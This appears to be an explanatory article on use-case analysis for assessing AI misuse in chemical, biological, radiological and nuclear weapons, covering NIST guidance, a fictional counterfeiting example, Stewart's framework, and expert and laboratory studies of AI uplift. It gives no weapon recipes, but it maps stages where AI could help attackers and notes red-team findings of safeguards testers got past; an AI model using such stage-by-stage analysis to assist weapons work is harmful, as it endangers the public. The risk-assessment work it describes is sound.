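# Use-case analysis for assessing how AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains

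## What a use-case is and how a list of them is built

Use-case analysis is a method for working out how people could misuse an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The analyst describes situations, called use-cases, that each specify a person or group, the system they use and their goal, and then assesses how much the system helps them reach it. Repeating this across a field of risk produces a list that developers can test their systems against and governments can use to decide which dangers need attention first.

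Analysts have applied use-case analysis to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A chatbot that explains science to students can explain it to anyone, and some specialised systems help researchers design new molecules. Whether these systems make an attack more likely also depends on other factors, such as whether the attacker has the necessary materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and whether they could already get the information elsewhere. There is no standard text on the method for this field, and many practitioners call it something else, such as threat profiling, but they work in a similar way and take some of their vocabulary from software design.

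### The parts of a use-case

A full use-case has seven parts. The first two are the actor, including their skills, money and helpers, and the actor's goal. The third is the AI system, because a public chatbot and a specialised design program offer different help to different people. The fourth is what the system contributes, such as an explanation, a design or a diagnosis of a failed attempt, and the fifth is the stage of the work at which it helps. The sixth is the baseline, which is what the same actor could do without the system, for example with a search engine and a textbook. The seventh is the consequence if the actor succeeds.

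Uplift is the gain over the baseline. A system can give fluent and correct answers and still provide no uplift if the actor could already get the same answers without it.

Large-scale harm usually takes many steps. The threat chain is the ordered set of stages that an actor must complete, and a misuse pathway is a route from intention to harm. A use-case normally covers help at one stage, so several use-cases can belong to the same pathway.

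### From software design to AI guidance

The Swedish engineer Ivar Jacobson developed use cases in the 1980s to describe what a planned program should do. Each is a short account of how a user, or "actor", works with the program step by step to reach a goal. In a use case for a cash machine, a customer inserts a card, enters a code and takes the money.

Around 2000, the computer scientists Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl adapted the technique to describe misuse cases, which are things a hostile person could do with the system that its builders want to prevent. Designers can draw misuse cases on the same diagram as ordinary use cases to see which function an attack exploits and which new function would block it. For the cash machine, a misuse case might be a thief watching the customer type the code, and the designer might add a shield over the keypad to prevent it.

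The term reached AI risk guidance through work on a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offers advice for that framework on events with very severe consequences. It adapts misuse cases from cybersecurity and points developers to detailed procedures from OWASP, a web application security project. It defines a misuse case as a way an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, on purpose or by accident.

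A developer who follows their advice starts from the intended use, looks for other beneficial uses and then for misuse cases, and lists the misuse cases with the key characteristics of each. One characteristic they single out is whether the adversary would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack someone else. Staff from security, product development, policy and ethics should take part, and outsiders should have a channel for reporting concerns. The organisation then uses the misuse cases in its risk assessments.

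The cash-machine thief exploits weaknesses in the system, whereas in a typical CBRN case the misuser takes a system that works as its makers built it and uses it to harm people who may never have used it themselves. The catalogues that Barrett and colleagues recommend for finding misuse cases deal mainly with attacks on software and machine-learning systems, so a CBRN analyst can borrow their form but has to find most of the contents elsewhere.

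NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline also known as AI 800-1, gives a fuller form. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many purposes, and it is "dual-use" if it could also seriously damage public safety. NIST recommends that developers list threat profiles before training such a model. Each profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. NIST adds that one capability may need several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state could use it in different ways.

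The developer next estimates how likely and how severe the harm in each profile would be. This step uses a baseline, the tools the actor already has, because NIST asks for the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to those tools.

The developer records the list, how it chose the profiles and judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating them. Coverage, the share of real misuse pathways that the list contains, is difficult to judge. NIST suggests looking for gaps with real data, case studies or expert opinion, but does not set a level that would count as adequate. It probably could not, because nobody has a complete list of the real pathways to compare with.

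The standing of the draft, NIST AI 800-1, is uncertain. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for this work, released it on 15 January 2025 and, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, took comments until 15 March. As of December 2025, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* had no entry after the close of comments. NIST's (2026) overview of its AI work, dated 27 March, lists three other publications in the same series but not AI 800-1. Developers can still use the draft's categories, but they should treat it as unfinished rather than as a standard in force.

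People who write about AI risk sometimes use a capability, a benchmark score or a red-team finding in place of a use-case. A capability is something a system can do, whoever is using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from a Washington research institute, calls a capability dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. A benchmark score is a system's result on a fixed set of tasks, usually with no actor or threat chain specified. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, issued in January 2026, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every purpose of evaluation. A red-team finding is a flaw that testers discovered by acting as adversaries, such as a safeguard they could get past. It shows that an actor could obtain the system's help, but not how useful that help would be.

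### Building a list: the case of forged banknotes

Counterfeiting is a convenient example because it has several stages, requires both knowledge and manual work, and involves no weapon. The details below are fictional.

The analyst first decides which harms and which AI systems to cover. In the banknote example, the harm is the loss to shops and banks from forged notes, and the systems are those that any member of the public can use. The analysis excludes accidents.

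In CBRN work, this choice determines much of the result. NIST's draft covers deliberate misuse of large foundation models. It leaves out accidents, which Barrett and colleagues include, and smaller specialised models, though NIST grants that people could misuse many of those too. Batalis judged in *AI and Biorisk*, a 2023 explainer from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that specialised biological tools did more than chatbots to extend what a trained scientist could do. A list of biological use-cases limited to NIST's scope could therefore miss some of the tools that matter most for such a scientist.

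Next come the dimensions, the parts of a use-case that the analyst allows to vary. The banknote list has three:

- Actors: an amateur working alone; a small group that includes a former print-shop worker; a criminal ring with its own designer, printer and press.
- Stages: studying the note, preparing the design, acquiring supplies, printing, and passing the notes to shops.
- Roles for AI: explaining, creating images, troubleshooting, and acting (carrying out a series of computer tasks without supervision).

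Three actors, five stages and four roles give 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 combinations. Listing cases by a rule like this is called enumeration, and it makes the analyst consider combinations they would not otherwise have thought of. Adding a fourth dimension with two values, such as a free chatbot and a paid one, would double the total to 120. But any factor the analyst didn't think of will be missing from every case on the list.

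One of the 60 is the amateur who uses AI for troubleshooting at the printing stage. Here it is in full:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | One person with no training in printing, a home printer, a few hundred euros and no helpers |
| Goal | To spend a few dozen forged notes in small shops |
| AI system | A public chatbot that can examine photographs |
| Contribution | Suggestions about what went wrong in a failed print |
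| Stage | Printing, the fourth of five |
| Baseline | Hobby forums, a printing manual and repeated attempts |
| Consequence | Shopkeepers lose the face value of the notes they accepted |

The analyst still has to estimate the uplift, which is the number of failed attempts the amateur would avoid. It could be zero if the fault lies in a cheap printer that advice can't improve.

The analyst then discards combinations that make no sense. Explanation could help at all five stages. Creating images helps only with design. Troubleshooting requires a faulty product, so it applies only to design and printing. A system that acts through a computer can search, edit files and place orders, but it cannot feed a press or hand a note over a counter, so it is excluded from printing and passing. That leaves 5 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 11 pairs of role and stage, or 33 combinations for the three actors.

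Each deletion needs a written reason so that others can challenge it. The reason about the press, for example, would no longer hold if the ring bought a software-controlled press.

### Comparing with the baseline

The remaining 33 are possible but not necessarily important. The next step is to compare the threats with and without AI, and Batalis built her explainer around this comparison. She first asked which biological threats exist without AI, both from people with little scientific knowledge and from trained scientists, and then asked what AI tools change.

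She answered the opening question by saying that a good deal is already possible. School courses, online lessons and the scientific literature teach the basic concepts, and she judged the barrier to information low even for beginners. AI's contribution depended on the user and the tool. A chatbot could save a novice the work of finding, selecting and simplifying sources, but she thought it unclear whether this gave any advantage over an internet search. It could speed up a scientist's routine tasks without changing what the scientist was able to do. Scientists could benefit throughout their work from biological design tools, which are programs that predict or design biological molecules and systems, but novices were unlikely to use them successfully.

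These verdicts describe the tools of autumn 2023 and need checking before they are applied to present systems. Batalis noted that chatbots able to operate the design tools for a beginner would change the assessment. Her advice to assess actors and scenarios one by one applies to later tools as well.

She also raised the possibility that some people who had thought an attack beyond them may try one if they believe a chatbot has made it easier. A simple comparison misses this effect, which would increase the number of actors even if the uplift for each of them were zero.

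Besides information, an actor needs tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to put into writing, like a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. Batalis insisted that producing anything harmful takes successful laboratory work as well as information. More recent experiments compared by CSIS fit that view. In one study, non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a task with several stages.

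An analyst who treated "AI helps novices with laboratory work" as a single use-case could cite either result. Splitting it into planning and bench stages removes the apparent conflict. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the lack of a significant effect does not rule out a modest one, so the trial does not show how much newer systems help at the bench.

The same comparison shortens the banknote list. Central banks publish the security features of their notes so that the public can check them, and at the study stage no actor needs AI to find them; six combinations go. The ring employs people who know the trade, and needs neither explanations at the other four stages nor troubleshooting, which removes six more. The group's print-shop worker makes explanations of design and printing superfluous, which removes two. Nineteen are left:

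| Stage | Explaining | Creating images | Troubleshooting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | none | none | none | none |
| Design | amateur | all three | amateur, group | all three |
| Supplies | amateur, group | none | none | all three |
| Printing | amateur | none | amateur, group | none |
| Passing | amateur, group | none | none | none |

Some of these deletions are open to dispute because they depend on defining uplift only as a gain in what the actor can do. An analyst who also counted time saved would restore several of the ring's cases, since experts can also work faster with help.

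### Ranking and revising

Nineteen cases may still be too many to test, so the analyst ranks them. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size. To estimate both, it wants developers to consider how many malicious actors there may be, what they want, what they can do, which physical barriers they face, and how well society could defend itself. The ring's cases would rank high on size of harm, because a ring can print far more notes than an amateur.

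The amateur's chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at the five stages, each assuming success at the stages before. If these chances are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is about 0.011. An AI system that creates images and raises the chance at the design stage from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the product to about 0.020. One that helps with troubleshooting and raises the chance at the printing stage from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase it to about 0.023. Troubleshooting has a slightly larger effect, even though it adds ten percentage points and image creation adds forty, because printing is the amateur's weakest stage.

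A system that did both would raise the chance to about 0.041, more than three and a half times the starting figure. An analyst who ranks use-cases one at a time can therefore underrate a system that gives moderate help at several stages of one pathway. CBRN analysts rarely have figures like these from experience. NIST accepts qualitative judgements alongside numbers, and asks developers to say where they are uncertain.

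Developers need to revise the list as AI systems change. Barrett and colleagues want them to look for misuse cases at every major phase of a system's life, from planning to decommissioning, and to review the list at chosen milestones or at least once a year, whichever comes sooner. NIST asks for a plan to add profiles as new misuse is discovered. It also suggests comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened once similar models were in use, which would give developers some evidence of how accurate those assessments were.

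Deleted cases need this attention as much as the ones that stayed. The analyst dropped AI that acts at the printing stage because software could not feed a press. A new product could make that reason obsolete, but the case would stay off the list unless someone reopened it. Some analysts instead start with a new tool and ask how people could misuse it, and they may notice such a change sooner.

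## One general list for all domains: Stewart's framework of 2024

Ian Stewart's *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024) lists five ways in which large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could help people produce CBRN weapons of any type. The forged-banknote example had 60 combinations for a single crime, and a list built the same way for every type of CBRN weapon would be far longer. Stewart heads the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre that works on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

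Stewart had given his reason ten days earlier in *A Research and Training Agenda on Artificial Intelligence for WMD Nonproliferation* (2024), where he wrote that there was so much hype about AI that researchers needed to identify specific use cases and pathways for misuse. Work on CBRN risks had just begun, and much of it covered only chemistry and biology.

The framework applies to models that companies offer to the public. Stewart accepts that governments and defence companies may train specialised models for weapons work, but he expects a company selling a general chatbot to take reasonable steps to prevent its use for such work.

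### Five kinds of help

Stewart uses "use-cases" and "pathways" interchangeably. Each is one kind of help that AI could give on many routes to harm.

| Stewart's pathway | What the model would do | His rating in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming a process | Break production into steps and identify the materials, equipment and expertise needed | Possible, but adds little to books and the web |
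| Technical assistance | Diagnose a user's problem from a description, log files, images or video | Possible with text; images and video may soon follow |
| Code for simulation | Write programs that evaluate a design or model a step of the process | Likely to be one of the key areas |
| Design of parts | Produce an engineering design that works | Beyond current models |
| Links to manufacturing services | Send a design to be made | Beyond current models, but likely once they can design |

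His example of technical assistance is a user who has machined a metal part and asks about flaws in its finish. For simulation, he expected LLMs at first to make existing specialist software easier to operate. In the longer term, they might replace it.

### Questions for sorting the list

To judge these pathways, Stewart announces four questions and then lists five:

- Can the model produce any relevant output at all?
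- Does it have a new role, or does it only repackage information that people can find online? He includes here the question of whether it can pass on tacit knowledge.
- Would it be reasonable and proportionate to expect the developer to prevent this output?
- Does the law forbid the output in some or all circumstances?
- How practical is it to control the output, given the spread of open-source models?

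For brainstorming, the answer is yes to the question about relevant output but no to the one about a new role, since the information is probably already in books and on the web. Stewart concludes that restricting brainstorming would be disproportionate in most cases. Restrictions also stop legitimate work, including that of nonproliferation researchers who want a model to analyse a text about weapons.

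Technical assistance raises the legal question because export controls cover assistance with weapons and dual-use technology. A company could breach them if its chatbot gives such help to foreign nationals. In Stewart's 2024 assessment, AI did not yet produce relevant output for design or manufacturing. Stewart kept both on the list anyway and said that preventing their use for weapons should become a priority if the capabilities emerged.

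The question about practical control does not decide any of the five entries, but Stewart returns to it when he discusses classifiers, which are programs that check a model's output for problematic text. Developers train classifiers on examples, so someone must first identify which outputs are problematic, and a list of use-cases is one starting point. But producers of open-source models were not releasing classifiers with their models, so part of the market lacked this form of control.

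Stewart's questions mix two subjects that an analyst would do better to keep separate. The questions about relevant output and a new role help establish how dangerous a kind of help is, while those about proportionality, law and practicality help decide what a developer should do about it. Help from an open-source model may be dangerous even if a developer cannot restrict it. If the analyst dropped it from the list as impractical to control, a government that could act in another way, such as by controlling equipment, would not learn of it. None of the five questions concerns the size of the harm or the number of people who might attempt it, although NIST's later draft includes both in the estimate of risk.

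### Roles for AI and full use-cases

Stewart's entries supply two of the seven parts of a full use-case, the AI system (in broad terms) and its contribution. His question about a new role adds a third, the baseline, which is what anyone can find in books or online. He leaves out the actor, the stage and the consequence, and the goal is only a general one, producing a weapon.

His entries are therefore roles for AI. They resemble one dimension of the banknote list, and an analyst who wants use-cases has to combine them with the other dimensions. Five roles, four domains and three types of actor give 60 combinations before the analyst adds stages of production.

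Leaving out the actor weakens the baseline most. Stewart's low rating for brainstorming is plausible for a state laboratory whose staff know the literature, but a beginner might gain a lot from the same chatbot, and a single rating cannot cover both. Technical assistance may instead help experienced actors more, because only someone who has already tried and failed has a fault to describe.

### What a general list gains and misses

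Leaving out the details of each weapon kept the list short and let Stewart include the nuclear domain, which other researchers were slow to take up. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, still found relatively little systematic academic research on whether LLMs could help nuclear weapons spread. Most scholars of AI and nuclear risk had written about the command of existing arsenals, strategic stability and crisis escalation. In *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, called its findings preliminary and listed developing shared threat models as future work.

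The neglect extends beyond the nuclear domain. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that safety work concentrates on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglects other weapons, as well as states and terrorist groups. Stewart's framework would help with only part of this, because it directs attention to all the domains but an analyst could work through its five entries without considering a different kind of attacker.

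Hersman and Nelson also argue that the technical steps differ so much between weapons that a safety test for one cannot replace a test for another. This counts against any general list, and Stewart concedes that identifying the full range of use-cases would require examining each technology separately. Bajema and Zarka took up that task in *Revolution or Evolution* (2025), going through weapon types stage by stage.

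Stewart's general list omits the two nuclear outcomes that experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum considered most severe, theft of material and sabotage of a facility, because neither involves producing anything. The experts thought AI might in theory help with planning or with deceiving staff, but they regarded access to nuclear material, rather than knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor. The Forum left out weapons development because outsiders can hardly assess it without classified information. An analyst who relied on only one of these two works would therefore miss most of what the other covers.

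Stewart's examples also cover the domains unevenly. His simulation examples come from nuclear and missile engineering, where computer modelling is essential, so his high rating for simulation may not apply to fields where laboratory skill matters more. Radiological weapons appear in the paper only as part of the term CBRN.

### How the ratings have aged

Stewart rated the models of early 2024, and his rating for design is now the most outdated. He wrote that LLMs appeared incapable of functional engineering designs, and cited his own cover picture, in which an image generator had filled the signs with gibberish. The picture was a poor basis for predicting progress in design, because models have since learned to design parts by writing programs for computer-aided design (CAD), and Stewart already considered writing code one of their strengths.

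In July 2026, de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà reported in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* on a test of 97 mechanical design problems. The four best models produced a valid three-dimensional shape about 99% of the time, but a valid shape may still be useless as a machine. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) uses simulation to test designs for 46 families of mechanisms, whose parts have to work together. Models that were good at visual 3D modelling were not always good at designing something that functioned, although physical tests and feedback about the faults improved their results. LLMs can now design real objects, but working machines remain difficult for them. Stewart's example of a possible future design was an aeroengine, which is much harder to design than a single part.

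Stewart thought links to manufacturing services would follow once models could design. That condition is now partly met, since the agents in *Can It Actually Work?* belong to a line of work on designs for 3D printing and machining. Natasha Bajema's *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (2024), a primer from the same centre as Stewart's paper, described automation tools that already connected chatbots to outside services such as email and payment applications. The uplift from a link to a manufacturer would also depend on what the manufacturer checks before accepting an order, so rating the model alone is not enough.

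Stewart's forecast for simulation has held up better. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) reviews the field and finds that most systems retrieve information, automate workflows, write code or set up simulations, much as he expected for the short term. *AutoFOAM* (2026) goes further with an agent that writes, runs and corrects fluid simulations from plain-language requests, using existing open-source software. The agent uses a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, instead of a closed commercial one, so safeguards on the large commercial chatbots would not cover it. This makes Stewart's question about practical control more pressing than it was in 2024. According to *MarkovSim* (2026), however, building a reliable simulation still takes experts, from setting up the model to interpreting the results.

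The best evidence on technical assistance comes from laboratory science. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that current models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The findings draw on two years of testing, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Stewart credited models only with diagnosing text logs, so his rating is out of date for chemistry and biology. The result does not extend to nuclear engineering. Better advice also does not guarantee that the person who receives it will succeed, as the laboratory trial with 153 participants suggests, and controlled studies are needed to test whether it helps people succeed.

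The case for the low brainstorming rating has also weakened. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports what appears to be the protocol-writing result that CSIS cited, in which non-experts with AI did far better than those with only the internet. A protocol is more than the outline of steps and equipment that Stewart had in mind, so the finding does not refute him outright. But it undermines his reasoning, because both groups could look up public information and the group with AI made much better use of it.

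There is less evidence of this kind in the nuclear domain. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), fourteen teams spent a day trying chatbots on problems in civil nuclear research. The models did best at early exploration, summarising literature and planning workflows, which is close to brainstorming. They had difficulty with novel materials. Researchers can already search the literature in their own field, so the uplift may be small.

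Developers now seem less willing than Stewart was to leave such help unrestricted. According to a 2026 industry report cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several leading companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. They did so without first establishing that the models added anything significant, which was Stewart's test.

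Experts still disagree about tacit knowledge. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports Stewart's more recent view that AI would not enable states to develop nuclear weapons they could not otherwise build, because it cannot supply the nuclear material and there is no evidence that LLMs can transfer the necessary tacit knowledge. He was speaking at an online event, probably the February briefing listed in UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026). In a RAND paper on biological weapons, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security, and that LLMs can put into words the elements that make a technical project succeed. Both positions could be right, since they concern different weapons and different actors. Even if Brent and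 McKelvey's argument also applied to nuclear weapons, Stewart's point about nuclear material would still stand.

Stewart expected his ratings to become outdated. He counted the models' weaknesses, such as their tendency to make things up, as "built-in" protection, and warned that this protection could disappear quickly. In December 2024, Bajema similarly argued that early assessments of the danger appeared overblown, but that the barriers might fall as models advanced.

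Stewart's list has stayed useful for longer than his ratings. Producing a weapon involves planning, solving problems, testing designs and making parts regardless of which AI models are available, and the studies of 2025 and 2026 still fit under his headings. An analyst can therefore keep the headings and replace the ratings, which is easier if each rating includes its date, the models it refers to, the actor it assumes and the evidence behind it. It also helps to write down in advance what would change a rating, as Stewart did for design and manufacturing. He kept both on the list even though models could do neither at the time, so an analyst using it in 2026 would know to check them again.

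## Use-cases by weapon type and stage: the Vienna and Middlebury study of 2025

For *Revolution or Evolution*, Natasha Bajema and Mara Zarka asked specialists how AI might help someone at each stage of developing a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Unlike Stewart, they drew up a separate list for each type of weapon. Bajema works at the James Martin Center, part of the Middlebury Institute in California, and Zarka at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, funded the year of research. Bajema and Zarka wrote for diplomats and officials who decide which threats deserve money and attention. The paper is dated September 2025 but was published on 29 January 2026.

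### A grid of thirty cells

The authors divide the development of a weapon into five stages:

- Research and development: gaining the necessary knowledge and applying it on a small scale.
- Acquisition: obtaining materials, equipment and places to work.
- Production: moving from small-scale work to quantity.
- Weaponisation: turning the product into a usable weapon.
- Delivery: getting the weapon to its target.

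They also distinguish predictive AI from generative AI, though some newer systems do both. Predictive AI finds patterns in carefully selected data and uses them to forecast or classify, for example to estimate when a factory machine will fail. Generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, learns from huge amounts of internet data and produces new text, pictures, code or designs.

The grid has 30 cells, one for each combination of three weapon types, five stages and two kinds of AI. It has no radiological category. Adding three types of actor, as in the banknote example, would raise the total to 90.

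Predictive tools need curated data, which owners often keep private or sell at a high price, while anyone can use a chatbot for little or nothing. Bajema and Zarka therefore expect advanced states to build their own tools. Poorer states and non-state groups will probably have to rely on public chatbots and whatever predictive software they can buy.

The authors filled the grid by looking for steps in weapons work that involve data. AI can help directly with a step if the relevant information is in a form that computers can process, or if computers and machines can do the manual work. It can help indirectly through technologies that link digital files to physical objects, such as 3D printers. An analyst can keep a list of use-cases up to date by rechecking any cell where the work has recently become digital.

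### What the tables contain

The appendix has one table for each weapon type, with a row for each stage and a column for each kind of AI. Each cell holds a few short phrases that name a task. If there were a table for forged banknotes, the cell for generative AI at the design stage might contain only "creating images of the note".

An entry of this kind gives four of the seven parts of a full use-case: the general goal, the kind of AI, its contribution and the stage. Stewart's list did not include the stage. The entry still omits the actor, the baseline and the consequence, and it does not estimate likelihood.

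All 30 cells contain at least one entry, so the tables do not show where AI would be useless. The banknote analyst, by contrast, deleted combinations that made no sense and gave a reason each time. The main text is more informative. For example, the authors write that AI has little relevant data to learn from at the weaponisation stage for biological weapons, because that work has few civilian uses. Yet the cells for this stage are as full as many others.

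The number of entries does not measure the danger either. The nuclear table includes ways existing nuclear powers might use AI with their arsenals, such as for maintenance and early warning, which would not help a newcomer obtain a weapon, and the chemical table repeats two rows.

The survey behind the tables had seven headings for each weapon type. Two of them, operational planning and disinformation, have no rows of their own in the tables, although respondents considered them the most immediate risks across all the weapon types. Most of the relevant entries appear under delivery, but the biological table has none for disinformation, even though Bajema and Zarka report an "overwhelming consensus" among respondents that disinformation from generative AI could make a biological attack worse. Comparing the finished tables with the survey headings would have revealed this omission.

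### How the authors consulted experts

The study relied on expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgements. Bajema and Zarka began with a literature review and preliminary interviews, which helped them choose their questions. They then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions, some answered on a fixed scale and others with room for written comments. People from government, universities and industry later discussed the findings at a workshop, where they imagined plausible near-term scenarios and identified the trends behind them.

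Respondents answered the sections that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions outside their field. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. The paper briefly summarises the full results, which ran to more than 200 pages. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the authors deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments.

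*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, defines expert elicitation more strictly, as formal methods that turn judgements into probabilities and quantify the uncertainty. Bajema and Zarka's survey did not produce probabilities, but it could still produce use-cases. A small panel is not a major handicap for that purpose, since one engineer who knows a production step well may add a case that nobody else would have thought of. Panel size and selection matter much more when the same experts rate how serious each case is.

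### Would anyone use AI for this?

Bajema and Zarka complain that the debate usually skips the basic question of why someone developing a weapon would use AI at all. They propose that analysts consider the choice from the weapon developer's point of view.

The analysis starts with the problem that AI is supposed to solve. Weapons programmes have refined many of their methods over decades, and AI may improve on these only slightly. Other obstacles are practical or political, such as finding rare materials or recruiting specialists. If there is still a real problem that AI could help solve, the analyst asks whether suitable data exist, because a model trained on data that do not represent the task will give unreliable answers. Data about weapons are often scarce, secret or privately held. The analyst then asks whether the gain in speed, secrecy, novelty or effectiveness would justify the cost,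 the extra expertise and the risk of relying on a new method.

This test goes further than a comparison with the baseline because it also covers whether the actor would want what AI could add. In the banknote example, creating images at the design stage stayed on the list for all three actors. But the criminal ring has its own designer, and if shops already accept its notes, it has little reason to replace a working design with a generated one, so the use-case fails the test for the ring. It passes for the amateur, who has no design and can try a chatbot for free.

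The test is most useful for custom-built AI, which requires computing power, curated data and skilled staff. It excludes far fewer uses of public chatbots, because asking a question takes almost no money or effort and even a small expected gain would justify it. The authors also assume that the actor weighs costs and benefits as "any rational actor" would. The test would therefore miss the people Batalis worried about, who attempt an attack because they overestimate what a chatbot can do for them.

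Bajema and Zarka do not record a verdict for any entry in their tables, so anyone who reuses the tables has to apply the test to each entry, separately for each type of actor.

### Capability and intent

Bajema and Zarka believe that writers on AI and biological weapons focus on what AI would enable people to do and neglect whether anyone intends to do it. These writers discuss "uplift" for novices and "raising the ceiling" for skilled actors, both of which concern capability.

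Intent is worth taking seriously partly because few non-state groups have moved from interest to action, even though information that could help someone cause biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get, use and control. Several of the experts interviewed thought risk analysts expected too much originality from attackers, who mostly keep to methods they know. States have more resources, but their decisions depend on political will and strategy. Their AI engineers and weapons scientists also rarely work in the same teams.

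The authors believe that neglecting intent has exaggerated concern about biology and drawn attention away from nuclear and chemical risks. They want each assessment to connect a particular actor's intent with a specific weapon and a concrete objective. A use-case would then state what the actor hopes to achieve with the weapon, instead of a general goal such as "producing a weapon".

A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, helps to show how intent and capability combine. They calculate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

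E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Intent mainly affects N and capability mainly affects P. Suppose that 100 amateurs a year try to forge banknotes, 1% succeed, and each success costs shopkeepers €500. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × €500 = €500. If AI doubles the chance of success, the loss rises to €1,000. If the easier method also attracts 50 more amateurs, it rises to 150 × 0.02 × €500 = €1,500.

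The formula supports Bajema and Zarka's point that a large gain in capability may add little harm where almost nobody tries. But the example also shows that capability can affect intent. People seldom begin a project they expect to fail, so the small number of past attempts may partly reflect how hard the work was. If AI makes the work easier, or seems to, the historical record becomes a less reliable guide to future attempts. Even a small N may be too large when a single success could kill very many people.

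AI developers are also poorly placed to assess intent. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes six attributes for describing attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six describe means rather than motive. This is reasonable for developers, who can recruit test participants with a given level of knowledge and give them a fixed amount of time, but cannot recruit people with a terrorist's motives. Bajema and Zarka wrote for governments, whose intelligence services can look for intent.

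### "An accelerator, not an equaliser"

Respondents broadly agreed that AI could speed up or improve many parts of weapons development, but that large barriers would remain. Bajema and Zarka describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps people who already have expertise and resources more than it helps novices catch up.

| Weapon type | Expected effect of AI | Main barriers that remain |
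|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | More efficiency, but little wider access | Nuclear material, large facilities, secret data, practical experience |
| Biological | Most help in early research | Laboratory skill, the unpredictability of living things, controls on dangerous materials |
| Chemical | Small gains | Access to materials, safe handling, practical skill |

For chemical weapons the authors add that existing methods often work well enough, which leaves little reason to innovate.

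They begin their explanation with the gap between digital and physical work. AI is good at modelling, searching and comparing designs, but a design that works in a simulation may fail in an experiment, and one that works in an experiment may be impossible to produce in quantity. An actor has to complete every stage, so rapid progress in research may only bring them sooner to a stage they can't complete. Tacit knowledge matters at many of these stages, and the authors doubt that AI can replace it.

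Novices also have difficulty judging what AI tells them, because chatbots can give wrong answers that sound plausible, and it takes expertise to notice. Many of the interviewed experts argued that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to put the answers into practice.

The paper is less consistent about who gains most. In the discussion of intent, the authors report that states with strong technical expertise do. In the section on biological and chemical trends, they say the greatest advantage goes to "mid-level actors", such as scientists who lack weapons-specific knowledge. For nuclear weapons, the effect may be larger for countries that are just starting than for established nuclear powers, which perfected their designs long ago. If AI helps mid-level actors more than the most capable ones, it has a kind of equalising effect by narrowing the gap between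 them. It could also increase the number of capable actors without helping complete beginners much.

### Comparing the finding with experiments

Experiments published in 2026 allow a check on part of this finding. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cited. Over eight weeks, novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, one group using AI and the internet and the other using the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, and succeeded at one task about six days earlier.

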